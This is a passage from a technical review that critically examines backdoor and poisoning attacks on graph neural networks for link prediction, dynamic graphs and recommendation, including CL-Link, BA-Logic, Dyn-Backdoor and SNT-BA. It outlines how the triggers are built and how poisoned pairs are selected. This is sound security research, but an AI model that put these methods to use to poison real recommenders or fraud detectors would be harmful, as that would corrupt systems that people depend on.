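| 0.40 | 93.68% | 1.77 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a higher floor makes the trigger denser and so strengthens its signal. But according to their formula, the floor should rarely have any effect on this graph. It can change the probability of a feature only if

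$$\frac{\log 2}{\log(1+c_{\max})} < p_{\text{floor}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c_{\max} > 2^{1/p_{\text{floor}}}-1.$$

A floor of 0.3 can change the probabilities only if some feature occurs in at least ten nodes of the joint neighbourhood. A floor of 0.2 requires 32 nodes, and a floor of 0.1 requires 1,024. Nodes in Citeseer have 2.8 neighbours on average, so a typical joint neighbourhood has about eight nodes. For a pair with a neighbourhood of that size, every floor from 0.10 to 0.30 gives the same probabilities, yet three quarters of the increase in ASR occurs in that range.

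The poisoned pairs could have unusually many neighbours, or the code could differ from the formula. The increase could also plausibly be due to chance, since it is 2.18 points and individual settings vary by about 2 to 3 points between runs.

### A small gain from choosing hard pairs

Replacing the lowest-scoring pairs with random non-links lowered the attack success rate by 2.15 points on average, with drops of 1.8 to 2.5 points across the four models. The effect is probably real, because it has the same sign and a similar size in all four. It looks a little more impressive in terms of failures, which fall from 9.0% of target pairs with random non-links to 6.9% with the lowest-scoring pairs.

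Still, this is weak evidence that the model learns an overriding rule. Training on random pairs produces nearly the same behaviour, so hard pairs can't be essential. The experiment also doesn't test what the model learned. If hard pairs produce a more general rule, their advantage should be largest on test pairs that a clean model scores very low. Breaking down the ASR by clean score would test this.

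The explanation also fits poorly with another part of the paper. Wang and colleagues argue that the BPD is low because the bridge makes a poisoned pair easy to fit, so training needs only small updates. But a pair that causes only small updates can't do much to override what the model has learned. For a pair labelled as linked, the loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the inner product is $p-1$. The gradient's size is 0.1 if the bridge alone raises $p$ to 0.9, but 0.8 if $p$ is still 0.2 with the bridge attached.

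Both claims could hold for different pairs. Many random pairs would become easy once they have a bridge, while the lowest-scoring ones would more often stay difficult and leave the model something to learn in training. If so, an attacker should rank pairs by their score with the bridge attached instead of their clean score, which Wang and colleagues didn't try.

Research on images gives mixed support for choosing hard cases. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that the examples a model tends to forget during poisoned training are especially effective for poisoning. But *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) found that an attack works much better with images that remain similar to their clean versions after the attacker adds the trigger. The closest equivalent for links might be pairs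 of nodes with many neighbours, since a bridge shifts their embeddings least, but a low clean score doesn't identify such pairs.

The poisoning rate may also hide some of the benefit. At 1%, the ASR has already levelled off, so better pairs can't raise it much. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) instead measured how much less poisoned data an attacker needs to match random selection. With access to the target model, careful selection of images reduced the amount needed by about 25% to 53%. The same comparison for links, at poisoning rates of perhaps 0.2% to 0.6%, would test the selection rule better than the 2.15-point difference at 1%.

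### Other encoders

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on Citeseer with three other encoders: a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; GraphSAGE, which combines information from a sample of a node's neighbours; and a GCN with three layers instead of two.

| Encoder | GAE | VGAE | ARGA | ARVGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer GCN | 93.12% | 94.23% | 92.91% | 92.34% |
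| Two-layer GAT | 96.60% | 97.79% | 96.40% | 95.80% |
| Two-layer GraphSAGE | 85.60% | 86.70% | 85.40% | 84.80% |
| Three-layer GCN | 92.60% | 93.70% | 92.40% | 91.80% |

The attack appears to work on all of them, but the differences between encoders are strangely uniform. For every model, the ASR is 3.46 to 3.56 points higher on GAT than on the two-layer GCN, 7.51 to 7.54 points lower on GraphSAGE, and 0.51 to 0.54 points lower on the three-layer GCN. The BPD is exactly 0.01 points higher on the three-layer GCN than on the two-layer GCN in all four cases.

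Separate experiments wouldn't normally agree so closely. Given the standard deviations, each difference in ASR should vary by roughly a point by chance. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, so these results are a poor basis for judging how well the attack transfers until someone reproduces them.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the lower ASR on GraphSAGE, that sampling neighbours dilutes the trigger, is also doubtful. Sampling can leave out a bridge only if a node has more neighbours than the sample size. Nodes in Citeseer have 2.8 neighbours on average, so this should be rare unless the sample is very small.

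## Poisoning without changing link labels

Link-Backdoor, the bridge attack and the shared trigger node of Sun and colleagues all label unlinked pairs as linked in the training data. A clean-label attack adds its trigger to training examples without changing their labels. The idea comes from image classification, where a wrongly labelled picture can reveal an attack. Xia, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* that simple filtering can catch wrongly labelled examples. A wrong label is less obvious on a link than on a picture.

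### A link's label is part of the graph

Marking an unlinked pair $u$ and $v$ as linked changes the adjacency matrix entry $A_{uv}$ from 0 to 1. Unless the training code separates the links used as labels from those used for message passing, the network also passes messages along this false link.

Suppose $u$ and $v$ have three neighbours each, and an attacker links a trigger node $t$ to both and marks the pair as linked. Each node now has five neighbours, so $\tilde{d}_u = \tilde{d}_v = 6$ with self-loops included. In a one-layer GCN, both embeddings contain the vector $(x_u + x_v)W/6$, which contributes $\lVert (x_u+x_v)W \rVert^2/36$ to their inner product. The false link therefore helps the model predict that same link, but not a link between a new target pair.

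The false link also closes a triangle, because $u$ and $v$ already share the neighbour $t$. Attaching $t$ to both ends of a real link creates a triangle too, and the only difference is that one of its three sides is genuine. Counting triangles therefore won't distinguish a clean-label attack from one that changes labels.

"Clean" describes only the label of the target pair, since the links that attach the trigger usually still count as true links in training.

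### What a data inspector could check

An inspector can sometimes check a link against an independent record, such as a paper's reference list for a citation or a bank's ledger for a transfer. Protein interactions are harder to check, because an interaction missing from a database may be one that nobody has looked for.

Even an accurate record may not show whether a link is suspicious. If an attacker sends money between two bank accounts they control, the transfer happened and the link is correct. The attacker needs false records mainly to link nodes that belong to other people.

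Without a record, the inspector could remove each known link in turn, score the pair with a clean model, and check the lowest-scoring links first. A clean GAE has an AUC of 91.0% on Cora, so a random non-link outscores about 9% of true links on average. If a false link scores like a random non-link, the inspector will check an average of about 490 of Cora's 5,429 true links before reaching it. At a poisoning rate of 1% of the nodes, there are only 27 false links.

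Some attacks would be easier to catch this way than others. The attack in *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* poisons the non-links with the lowest scores, so its false links would appear near the top of the list. A clean-label attack on real links adds no false link between the target nodes, so the inspector would have to notice the trigger nodes and their links instead.

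### CL-Link

Mo, Xu and Xing (2025), in *Clean-label backdoor attack on link prediction task*, propose an attack of this kind, CL-Link. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Choose target links in the training data and attach a subgraph to each as the trigger.
2. Leave each target link's original state as it is, and use that state as the label.
3. Fit the features of the trigger nodes using the model's gradients and the similarity between the trigger nodes and existing nodes.
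4. Train the model on the resulting graph.

The attacker must be able to add nodes and links, and needs a model to compute gradients. An attacker with white-box access can use the target model, and one without it could in principle use a surrogate.

Mo and colleagues present similarity as a way to make the attack effective, but a trigger that resembles existing nodes should also be harder to spot. Both effects make sense in a graph with strong homophily. Like the bridge nodes, a trigger that resembles both nodes in a pair can raise the inner product even in a clean model.

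Keeping the original state allows two different backdoors, depending on which pairs the attacker poisons:

| Type of attack | Training pair that gets the trigger | Its label | Intended effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed label | Unlinked | Changed to "linked" | An unlinked pair looks linked |
| Clean label, real links | Linked | Stays "linked" | An unlinked pair looks linked |
| Clean label, non-links | Unlinked | Stays "unlinked" | A real link looks absent |

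The last type could hide a connection between two fraudulent accounts, which Link-Backdoor can't do. But it may fail because many training pipelines use a random sample of non-links, which the attacker usually can't control. With 85% of Cora's links used for training, each round would sample about 4,600 of the 3.66 million unlinked pairs. Even if the code drew a new sample every round, a given poisoned pair would have only a 22% chance of appearing at least once in 200 rounds. The original GAE doesn't present this obstacle because its training loss covers all pairs.

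Mo and colleagues tested CL-Link on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and the highest ASR was 97.69%, at a poisoning rate of 5%. On Cora, that rate would mean about 135 poisoned pairs if the base is the number of nodes, or 231 if it is the number of training links in an 85% split. The attack with a shared trigger node exceeded 99% against GAE on Cora and Citeseer at a rate of 1% of the nodes. The papers may count successes differently, but leaving link labels unchanged seems to make the attack less effective.

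### Why the model may ignore a trigger on a real link

When an attacker labels two unrelated papers as linked, little in the data besides the trigger explains the label. The model can predict a real citation from the papers' words and neighbours, without using the trigger.

For a pair labelled "linked", the loss gradient has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the link. Before the trigger has any effect, a real link with a probability of 0.9 has a gradient of size 0.1, while a false link with a probability of 0.1 has a gradient of size 0.9, so the false link pushes the weights nine times as strongly.

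The difference is smaller early in training. A new model with small random weights gives every pair a probability near 0.5, so real and false links affect the weights about equally at first. If the same trigger features appear on many real links, the model may learn to use them before it learns the ordinary evidence. This gives a clean-label attack some chance of working, especially with a constant trigger and a high poisoning rate.

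CL-Link addresses this difficulty mainly by fitting the trigger with gradients. But as with bridge nodes, a trigger that already works well leaves the model less to learn. If a real link has a probability of 0.8 and the fitted trigger adds 2 to its inner product, the size of the loss gradient with respect to that inner product falls from 0.2 to 0.03.

A high ASR could mean that the model learned to associate the trigger with links, or that the fitted features raise the score of almost any pair, even in a model not trained on the trigger. The second explanation is plausible because bridges changed most of a clean model's predictions in the bridge attack. CL-Link's ASR of 97.69% is consistent with either. Testing the same fitted triggers on a clean model would show how much the poisoning adds to the ASR. Attaching those triggers to the same number of unlinked training pairs, but labeling the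 pairs as linked, would then show how much ASR is lost by leaving labels unchanged.

### Evidence from node classification

The clean-label difficulty is easier to see in node classification, where several groups have measured it. When the attacker could change labels, the random-subgraph attacks and GTA that Chen and colleagues tested had average ASRs of about 94% and 82% on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, ran clean-label versions on the same three graphs. Their results for three classifiers average 13% for random subgraphs and 41% for GTA. The budgets and training settings differ, but probably not enough to explain such large drops.

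Poisoning more nodes didn't help much either. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of poisoned nodes on Pubmed from 100 to 300, the ASR of clean-label GTA went from 38.4% to 38.7%. They also measured how often trigger nodes were among the three nodes that mattered most for a prediction. On Cora, the share was 12.3% for random subgraphs, 21.0% for GTA and 42.4% for UGBA, the attack that makes triggers resemble their targets, and the ASRs follow the same order. In *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem for whole graphs, where the ordinary patterns of the target class overshadow the trigger.

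Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the attack's chance of success when few of the important neighbours are trigger nodes. The bound is too loose to explain the measurements. For Cora, which has 1,433 features and about 18 per paper, the bound is at least 98% with five important neighbours, even if none of them is a trigger node.

Successful clean-label attacks on nodes tend to combine two remedies. The first is to poison nodes that the model finds hard to classify. Xia and colleagues choose nodes of the target class with low confidence and few neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues choose nodes with a low probability for the target class and high uncertainty over all classes. For links, the equivalent would be real links with low scores, such as citations between papers that have little in common. If Zhang and colleagues' score were applied to links, it would be

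$$U(p) = (1-p) - p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. It would therefore favour links that the model gets wrong without being sure of itself.

The other remedy, a fitted trigger, seems to matter more. When Zhang and colleagues added their selection rule to earlier attacks, ECGBA's ASR on Cora rose from about 35% to 57%, but UGBA's stayed between 68% and 69%. Their own attack, BA-Logic, reached about 98%.

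Xia and colleagues change existing features instead of adding nodes. They set 5% of a node's features to fixed values, chosen to raise a surrogate model's confidence in the target class. With 2% of Cora's training nodes poisoned, the attack had an ASR of 98.89% against a GCN, compared with 61.67% when both the feature values and the nodes were random. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes another attack that leaves labels and links unchanged. Both attacks are called CGBA, and Xing and Xu later worked on CL-Link. Links in the benchmark graphs have no features of their own, which is one reason for CL-Link to attach a subgraph.

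Clean labels might also help an attack evade some defences. RIGBD, for example, deletes links at random and looks for nodes whose predictions vary. Zhang and colleagues argue that it misses BA-Logic because a poisoned node already belongs to the target class, so removing the trigger barely changes the prediction. But clean labels can't be the whole explanation. The same reasoning should apply to the clean-label version of UGBA, yet RIGBD cut that attack's ASR to 0.19% on Arxiv, a large citation graph, while BA-Logic kept an ASR of 93.23%.

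### BA-Logic applied to links

Zhang and colleagues also adapted BA-Logic to link prediction. A small neural network generates the trigger's features and links, and the attacker attaches the trigger to one end of the pair, $u$. The importance of a node $j$ is the size of the prediction's gradient with respect to that node's features,

$$S(j) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial p(u,v)}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert_2.$$

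The generator's loss penalises it unless the total importance of the trigger nodes exceeds that of $u$'s clean neighbours by a margin $T$:

$$L_A = \sum_{(u,v)} \max\left(0,\; T - \sum_{t \in \text{trigger}} S(t) + \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}_u} S(w)\right).$$

A second loss term trains the generator to make the surrogate predict a link. This term is necessary because importance measures only the size of a node's effect, so a trigger node could be very important and still lower the link score.

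In a one-layer GCN, the importance of a node linked only to $u$'s end of the pair is

$$S(j) = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert W z_v \rVert_2}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\tilde{d}_j}}.$$

Only $\tilde{d}_j$ differs between such neighbours of $u$, so a trigger node with few neighbours has higher importance than a well-connected real node, whatever its features. In the two-layer surrogate, features can affect the comparison because of the ReLU, but high importance still partly reflects how few links the trigger has.

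A fixed trigger attached to one node in each pair would raise the scores of some pairs and lower those of others, but a generator that adapts the trigger to each pair could avoid this. The adapted trigger might also raise scores in a clean model, so BA-Logic needs a clean-model control as much as CL-Link does.

The table gives the ASR in percent, followed by the accuracy on clean data, averaged over three target models.

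| Graph | BA-Logic | Shared trigger node | Link-Backdoor | Link-Backdoor with particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.01 / 79.59 | 91.32 / 80.43 | 68.06 / 76.17 | 61.35 / 79.45 |
| CS | 95.13 / 79.65 | 89.62 / 81.95 | 57.67 / 78.49 | 67.14 / 76.13 |
| Physics | 93.81 / 63.02 | 48.32 / 62.77 | 61.89 / 63.44 | 39.27 / 64.09 |

The Link-Backdoor results are probably wrong. All four of its ASRs on Cora and CS also appear, in the same adjacent pairs, in the paper's results for two unrelated attacks on graph classification. Its two ASRs on Physics, 39.27% and 61.89%, each differ by one digit from another adjacent pair in those results, 19.27% and 71.89%. This looks like a copying error, so the table doesn't justify ranking BA-Logic above Link-Backdoor.

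The comparison with the shared trigger node is also hard to interpret. That attack normally changes labels, and Zhang and colleagues describe clean-label adaptations only for node-classification attacks. If they restricted the shared node to real links, its ASR may have fallen to 48.32% on Physics because attacking without changing labels is harder. Otherwise, the result conflicts with the ASRs above 97% that Sun and colleagues measured on that graph.

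BA-Logic's own ASRs would be impressive if the target pairs were unlinked. But the general evaluation protocol sets aside half of the samples at random and uses half of those as targets, so the targets for link prediction could be real links, many of which a clean model would predict correctly anyway. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but they list no clean model for link prediction, and the 63% accuracy on Physics isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing on equal numbers of links and non-links.

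## Graphs that change over time and recommendation

The attacks described so far assume that the graph stays the same and that the model scores each pair of nodes separately. An online shop fits neither assumption, because new purchases change its graph every day and it shows each customer a short list of the highest-scoring products. *Dyn-Backdoor* targets changing graphs, and the more recent SNT-BA attack targets ranked lists.

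### Predicting the next snapshot

Dynamic link prediction divides a graph's history into snapshots. Every snapshot has the same $N$ nodes and contains the links from one period, such as all emails that a company's employees sent each other in a given week. The model takes the adjacency matrices of the last $T$ snapshots and predicts the next one:

$$(A_{t-T}, \ldots, A_{t-1}) \longmapsto A'_t.$$

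Links can disappear as well as appear, so the model also has to predict which existing links will recur. Much of the evidence for this comes from the past links between a pair of nodes. Two people who exchanged emails in each of the last ten weeks will probably do so again, whatever their neighbours do.

*Dyn-Backdoor* came out as a preprint in 2021, a year before Link-Backdoor, and appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Network Science and Engineering* in 2024. Its trigger is a sequence of $T$ subgraphs, one per snapshot. The attacker can use it to make the model predict a link that won't exist or miss one that will, which Link-Backdoor can't do.

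The backdoor is narrower in another respect, because the attacker chooses one target link in advance and fits the trigger to it, whereas Sun and colleagues' shared trigger node is supposed to work on any unlinked pair.

### How Dyn-Backdoor builds its trigger

The attacker needs part of the training data, permission to change links in it, and the model's gradients during training. The procedure is roughly as follows:

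1. Train the link predictor on clean data for 100 epochs.
2. Use a second network, the generator, to produce an initial trigger. The generator contains an LSTM, a component that carries information from one time step to the next. Its output is a $T \times N$ table of numbers between 0 and 1.
3. Insert the initial trigger into the training sequences and compute the gradient of the loss for each of its links. Keep the $m = tNT$ links with the largest gradients in absolute value, where $t$ is a chosen fraction.
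4. Update the generator to reduce the loss, and repeat.
5. Of all the triggers produced along the way, use the one with the lowest loss to poison the training data.

The shape of the generator's output suggests that the trigger replaces one row of the adjacency matrix in each snapshot. That row would hold the links between one node in the target pair and all other nodes.

The loss is $L_{\text{atk}} + \beta L_r$, with $\beta = 0.5$. The first term is the mean squared difference between the predicted and intended states of the target link. The second is the same difference over the whole predicted snapshot, and it discourages triggers that disturb other links.

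Link-Backdoor uses only the sign of each gradient, whereas step 3 ranks the links by gradient size.

*Dyn-Backdoor* describes this design as a generative adversarial network (GAN). In an ordinary GAN, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated examples from real ones, which forces the generator to produce realistic output. But here the "attack discriminator" is the link predictor. The procedure never compares the trigger with real link histories, so how well the trigger is concealed depends on the size limit $m$ and the second loss term.

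The size limit grows with the number of nodes. For hiding links, $t$ is 0.05, which allows an average of about 8 changed links per snapshot in the smallest test network and 101 in the largest. The largest is a network of leaked emails from the US Democratic National Committee (DNC), where the average person has 38.7 links over all 575 days. Even the smaller limit for creating links, $t = 0.03$, allows 61 changes per snapshot there. It would be easy to notice someone whose recorded correspondence suddenly grew that much.

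### Results on four small networks

The experiments use four networks without node features: DNC (2,029 people), Radoslaw (emails between 167 employees of a company), Contact (encounters between 274 people carrying wireless devices) and Fb-forum (messages between 899 students).

The five target models, DDNE, DynAE, DynRNN, DynAERNN and E-LSTM-D, combine autoencoders and recurrent networks. They read the links in each snapshot directly instead of passing messages between neighbours, so the results are weak evidence about GNNs. They also don't have the limit on message range that constrains a trigger in a GCN.

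Each of the two goals had 50 target links. The clean model scored the links to be hidden above 0.9 and the links to be created below 0.1, so the trigger had to reverse confident predictions. The ASR is the share of the clean model's correct predictions, one per time step, that the attack changed, averaged over the target links.

The paper's main result is an ASR of more than 90%. The table below shows the results on Radoslaw, including tests where the attacker fitted the trigger to one model and used it to poison another. The means and the figures for other models' triggers are calculated.

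| Target model | Hiding a link, own trigger | Hiding a link, other models' triggers | Creating a link, own trigger | Creating a link, other models' triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDNE | 100.0% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| DynAE | 100.0% | 74.7% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| DynRNN | 97.2% | 80.7% | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| DynAERNN | 63.4% | 32.5% | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| E-LSTM-D | 75.0% | 26.9% | 91.4% | 60.4% |
| Mean | 87.1% | 61.8% | 91.6% | 79.4% |

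Transfer costs about 25 points for hiding links and 12 for creating them, compared with 2.77 for Link-Backdoor. These five models differ more in design than the static ones, which may be why. (The paper's text gives 63% for attacking DynAERNN with a trigger fitted to DDNE, but its table has 26.9%. The higher figure belongs to DynAERNN's own trigger.)

When the attack succeeded, the model usually predicted the link with high probability. With the models' own triggers, the mean predicted probability among successes ranged from 73% for DynAERNN to 99% for DDNE. For ERB on a static graph, it was only 58.7%.

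A simple baseline can outperform the generator. On DNC with DynRNN as the target, the generator's ASR for hiding links was 45.5%, while a baseline that took gradients from a single epoch reached 97.0%. *Dyn-Backdoor* suggests that a generator has difficulty finding good triggers in this network because it is larger and sparser than the others. It also mentions slow convergence on large datasets but gives no running times. The largest network tested had 2,029 nodes, so the computation needed for a real social network is unknown.

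A clean-model control would be especially useful for the results on hiding links, because the trigger's definition allows it to change the target pair's own history. If the trigger erases the recent emails between two people, a model trained on clean data would probably also predict that they won't write to each other next week.

### A trigger that takes time to attach

A static trigger works from the moment the attacker attaches it until it is removed. With a trigger spread over time, the attacker has to start $T$ periods in advance, because nobody outside the company can add emails to last month's records.

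Suppose that $T = 3$ and that the trigger links the target node to $a$ in the first snapshot, $b$ in the second and $c$ in the third. An attacker who adds these links in weeks 1, 2 and 3 controls the prediction for week 4. But the prediction for week 5 uses weeks 2 to 4, so the links to $b$ and $c$ are now in the first and second snapshots. To control both predictions, the attacker would need links to $a$ and $b$ in week 2, $b$ and $c$ in week 3, and $c$ in week 4. If the trigger also requires some links to be absent, these requirements can conflict.

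So the attacker can generally line up the trigger only once every $T$ periods, unless the trigger still works when somewhat misaligned. Using the same subgraph in every snapshot would avoid the problem, but the trigger would then be static. The experiments seem to insert the whole trigger into each test sequence separately, but these sequences would overlap on a live network. An ASR of 100% over all time steps therefore doesn't mean that a real attacker could control the prediction at every step.

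Spreading the trigger over time may still have advantages. A defender who inspects one snapshot at a time sees only part of it, and the order of events can be distinctive even if each event is common. *Dyn-Backdoor* argues that a static trigger usually can't capture how a graph evolves. But its three baselines (random links, gradients from one epoch, and a generator used only once) don't include a constant trigger of the same size, so they don't test whether varying the trigger over time helps.

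### Later attacks on temporal graphs have no trigger

No later backdoor on dynamic link prediction seems to have appeared. The attacks since then mostly target temporal GNNs, many of which work on continuous-time graphs, where each interaction has an exact time and there are no snapshots. They aim to make the model less accurate:

- Lee, Lee and Shin, in *Spear and Shield*, attack link prediction on continuous-time graphs and propose a defence.
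- Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025), in *LoReTTA*, remove influential links and replace them with false ones, without needing a surrogate model. Performance fell by an average of 29.47% over four datasets and four models.
- *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025) uses a surrogate to select a small set of nodes whose links do the most damage.
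- Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MemFreezing*, consider an attacker who knows the existing nodes and links but not the future ones.

That last restriction would also matter for a backdoor, because an attacker who fits a trigger to the whole recorded sequence, as in *Dyn-Backdoor*, uses information that nobody has while the events are still happening. The trigger would also have to be redefined for continuous time, because the model could respond to the exact intervals between interactions as well as their order.

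A live system usually retrains as new data arrive, and training on later clean data might weaken the backdoor. *BadGCL* (2026) studies persistent backdoors in graph models that learn continually, but the effect of retraining on a backdoored link predictor is unknown.

### Recommendation as competition for places

A recommender can treat users and items as two kinds of nodes in a graph, with a link wherever a user bought, rated or visited an item. It scores the missing user–item links and shows each user the items with the highest scores. An item's score matters only relative to other items' scores for the same user, so there is no fixed threshold to pass.

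Most attacks on recommenders are shilling attacks, where the attacker creates many fake accounts to interact with the items to be promoted. In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Jin and colleagues try to achieve more with one fake user. They describe their attack, SNT-BA, as the first backdoor on graph-based recommendation. The goal is to promote 20 target items to a target group of users once the attacker links the fake user to those items.

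They demonstrate it on LightGCN, a recommender that drops the feature matrix and weight matrices of a GCN. Every user and item starts with its own learned vector, and each layer computes

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}\, h_w^{(k-1)},$$

where $d$ is a node's number of links. The final embedding is the sum of the vectors from all layers.

To create the fake user's vector, Li and colleagues average the vectors of the target items and feed the result to a small two-layer network. They train this network together with the recommender, using three losses. Write $r_{ui}$ for the score of item $i$ for user $u$, and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function. Leaving out the terms that penalise large parameters, the losses are

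$$L_{\text{trigger}} = -\sum \ln \sigma(r_{ts} - r_{tp}), \quad L_{\text{limit}} = -\sum \ln \sigma(r_{tp} - r_{tn}), \quad L_{\text{rec}} = -\sum \ln \sigma(r_{ui} - r_{uj}).$$

- $L_{\text{trigger}}$ increases exposure. For a target user $t$, it pushes each target item $s$ above a rival item $p$ of the same type.
- $L_{\text{limit}}$ keeps the rankings stable by pushing items of that type above unrelated items $n$. Without it, repeated training with the trigger would drive the rivals away from the target users, and the recommender would stop showing items that these users used to see.
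- $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the usual training loss for ranking. For any user $u$, it pushes an item $i$ that the user interacted with above an item $j$ that they didn't.

The recommender minimises a weighted sum of the three.

The fake user links only to items, so this trigger directly affects only the item in each target pair. That is a weakness in ordinary link prediction, because the effect depends on the other node. In recommendation, the attacker can choose a group of users with similar tastes. If their embeddings point in broadly the same direction, one shift in an item's embedding can raise its score for all of them.

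### Results on four recommendation datasets

The datasets are Gowalla (visits to places), Amazon (books), Yelp (local businesses) and MovieLens (films). Li and colleagues report three measures:

- ACC, the access rate, is the share of target users for whom the attack succeeds.
- CVR, the coverage rate, is the average share of target items among a target user's top ten.
- HR@20 measures ordinary recommendation quality from the top 20 items.

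AutoAttack, the strongest of the shilling attacks compared, adds 10% fake users. The last column is calculated from the clean model's HR@20 and the backdoored model's HR@20 with the trigger.

| Dataset | SNT-BA, ACC / CVR | AutoAttack, ACC / CVR | HR@20, clean model | HR@20, backdoored, no trigger | HR@20, backdoored, with trigger | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 99% / 92% | 87% / 77% | 0.5322 | 0.5157 | 0.4997 | 6.1% |
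| Amazon | 99% / 87% | 82% / 64% | 0.2013 | 0.1854 | 0.1709 | 15.1% |
| Yelp | 100% / 71% | 81% / 56% | 0.3412 | 0.3372 | 0.3245 | 4.9% |
| MovieLens | 100% / 89% | 85% / 65% | 0.7605 | 0.7484 | 0.7324 | 3.7% |

According to the abstract, the target items reach at least 50% exposure for 99% of the target users, while recommendation performance falls by about 5%. Both results need some interpretation.

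The introduction words the first half differently, as exposure to at least 50% of the target users in 99% of cases. The results section counts target users who have target items in their top ten, which could mean just one item. But on Gowalla, a baseline attack that imitates the most active target users has an ACC of 42% and a CVR of 53%. If one target item were enough for success, the other 58% of users would have none, and the average coverage couldn't be above 42%. So the abstract's version is probably right, and success means that target items fill at least half of the list.

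The attack lowers HR@20 by at most 3.3 percentage points on every dataset, but the relative drop on Amazon is 15.1%, and about half of it occurs before anyone attaches the trigger. Li and colleagues' table of decline rates before the trigger mixes absolute and relative figures. It gives the absolute difference for Gowalla and MovieLens, the relative difference for Amazon, and 0.0394 for Yelp, which matches neither.

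The reported HR@20 is also hard to reconcile with its definition. Li and colleagues define it as the share of the top 20 items that the user interacted with. MovieLens users have 21.6 interactions on average, so if a fifth of the data is held out for testing, about 4.3 of them would be in the test set. The average HR@20 on held-out data then couldn't exceed 0.22, yet the reported value for the clean model is 0.76. Either the calculation includes training interactions, or HR@20 is the usual hit rate, which is the share of users with at least one relevant item in the list. The usual hit rate would hide a lot of damage, because a list could lose most of its relevant items and still count as a hit.

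Some damage to the target users' lists seems unavoidable, because at a CVR of 92% the attacker's items take up about nine of the ten places. This may barely change the average over all users if the target group is small, but Li and colleagues don't say how large it is. They also don't report how often the target items are recommended to users outside the group, so it's unclear how selective the backdoor is.

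The case for $L_{\text{limit}}$ is stronger. Before the attack, these items had an exposure on Yelp of 11.8% in a clean model, 10.0% in the backdoored model with $L_{\text{limit}}$, and 6.3% in the backdoored model without it. The pattern is the same on the other datasets. Exposure after the trigger is much higher than any of these figures, so the trigger clearly has a strong effect on the backdoored model. Its effect on a clean model is unknown.

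Li and colleagues also tried a separate trigger for each target item. Coverage rose slightly, but recommendation quality fell substantially, even with the smallest triggers. They attribute this to false information spreading through a three-layer recommender to unrelated users and items. The result favours a shared trigger node over the bridge attack's use of a separate one for every poisoned pair. But the bridge attack works on static graphs with two-layer models, and neither paper reports tests in the other's setting.

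### The attacker has to train the recommender

The recommender is trained to minimise three losses, two of which are the attacker's, so the attacker needs to run the training or change its code. Li and colleagues call LightGCN a surrogate model, which suggests an attack that transfers to a recommender the attacker can't reach, but they describe no separate victim model. Their results don't show that someone who only adds false purchase records could plant this backdoor.

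That makes the comparison with shilling uneven. SNT-BA adds one fake user, while a random shilling attack on Yelp adds about 6,400, equal to 20% of the user base, but the shilling attacker only needs to open accounts.

The fake user's vector is a further obstacle when the attacker wants to use the backdoor. In LightGCN, a user's starting vector is a learned parameter, and a customer who opens an account can't set it. The attacker would have to write the generated vector into the model's table of embeddings. (In a recommender that computes starting vectors from user profiles, the attacker could instead look for a profile that produces the right vector, but LightGCN doesn't do this.)

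The freedom to choose that vector probably explains much of the attack's strength. An average item on Gowalla has about 25 links. If the fake user links to it and to 19 others, the fake user's vector reaches the item with weight $1/\sqrt{20 \times 26} \approx 0.044$ in the first layer, compared with 0.033 for an average real user, who has about 34 links. One ordinary account with such a small advantage could hardly put an item into thousands of top-ten lists, but it could if its vector were very long or if the recommender had been trained to respond to that particular vector. Measuring the vector's length, or repeating the test with a vector that the recommender learned from the fake user's purchases, would show how much the attack depends on choosing the vector.

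Unlike an ordinary seller, a malicious supplier of trained recommenders would have all the necessary access, at least until the shop retrained the model.

### Edge classification and knowledge graphs

Backdoors on other edge-level tasks are even rarer. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) marks only two attacks in its table as edge-level: Link-Backdoor and the shared trigger node of Sun and colleagues. A year later, Liu and Li still described existing graph backdoors as either node-level or graph-level, and listed attacks that work across tasks as future research.

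A search found no published backdoor attack on edge classification, although the task has security uses. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such use, an intrusion detector based on the E-GraphSAGE model. In its graph, nodes are endpoints in a computer network and links are flows of traffic between them, with features that include duration, number of bytes and packet size. The detector classifies each flow as malicious or harmless. The training graph for a single threat, Neris, has 540,679 nodes and 1,409,672 links, far more than any graph in the link-prediction experiments. The paper studies changes to the graph's structure that help malicious traffic escape detection, not backdoors.

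In principle, a backdoor might be easier to plant here than in a link predictor. Links in this graph carry data, and anyone who controls an infected machine can shape its traffic, so an attacker could use an unusual combination of duration and size as the trigger. The classes are also fixed, so a trigger can push every flow in the same direction, towards "harmless", as in node classification. The model computes embeddings for endpoints that weren't in the training data, so the attacker could activate the backdoor from new machines.

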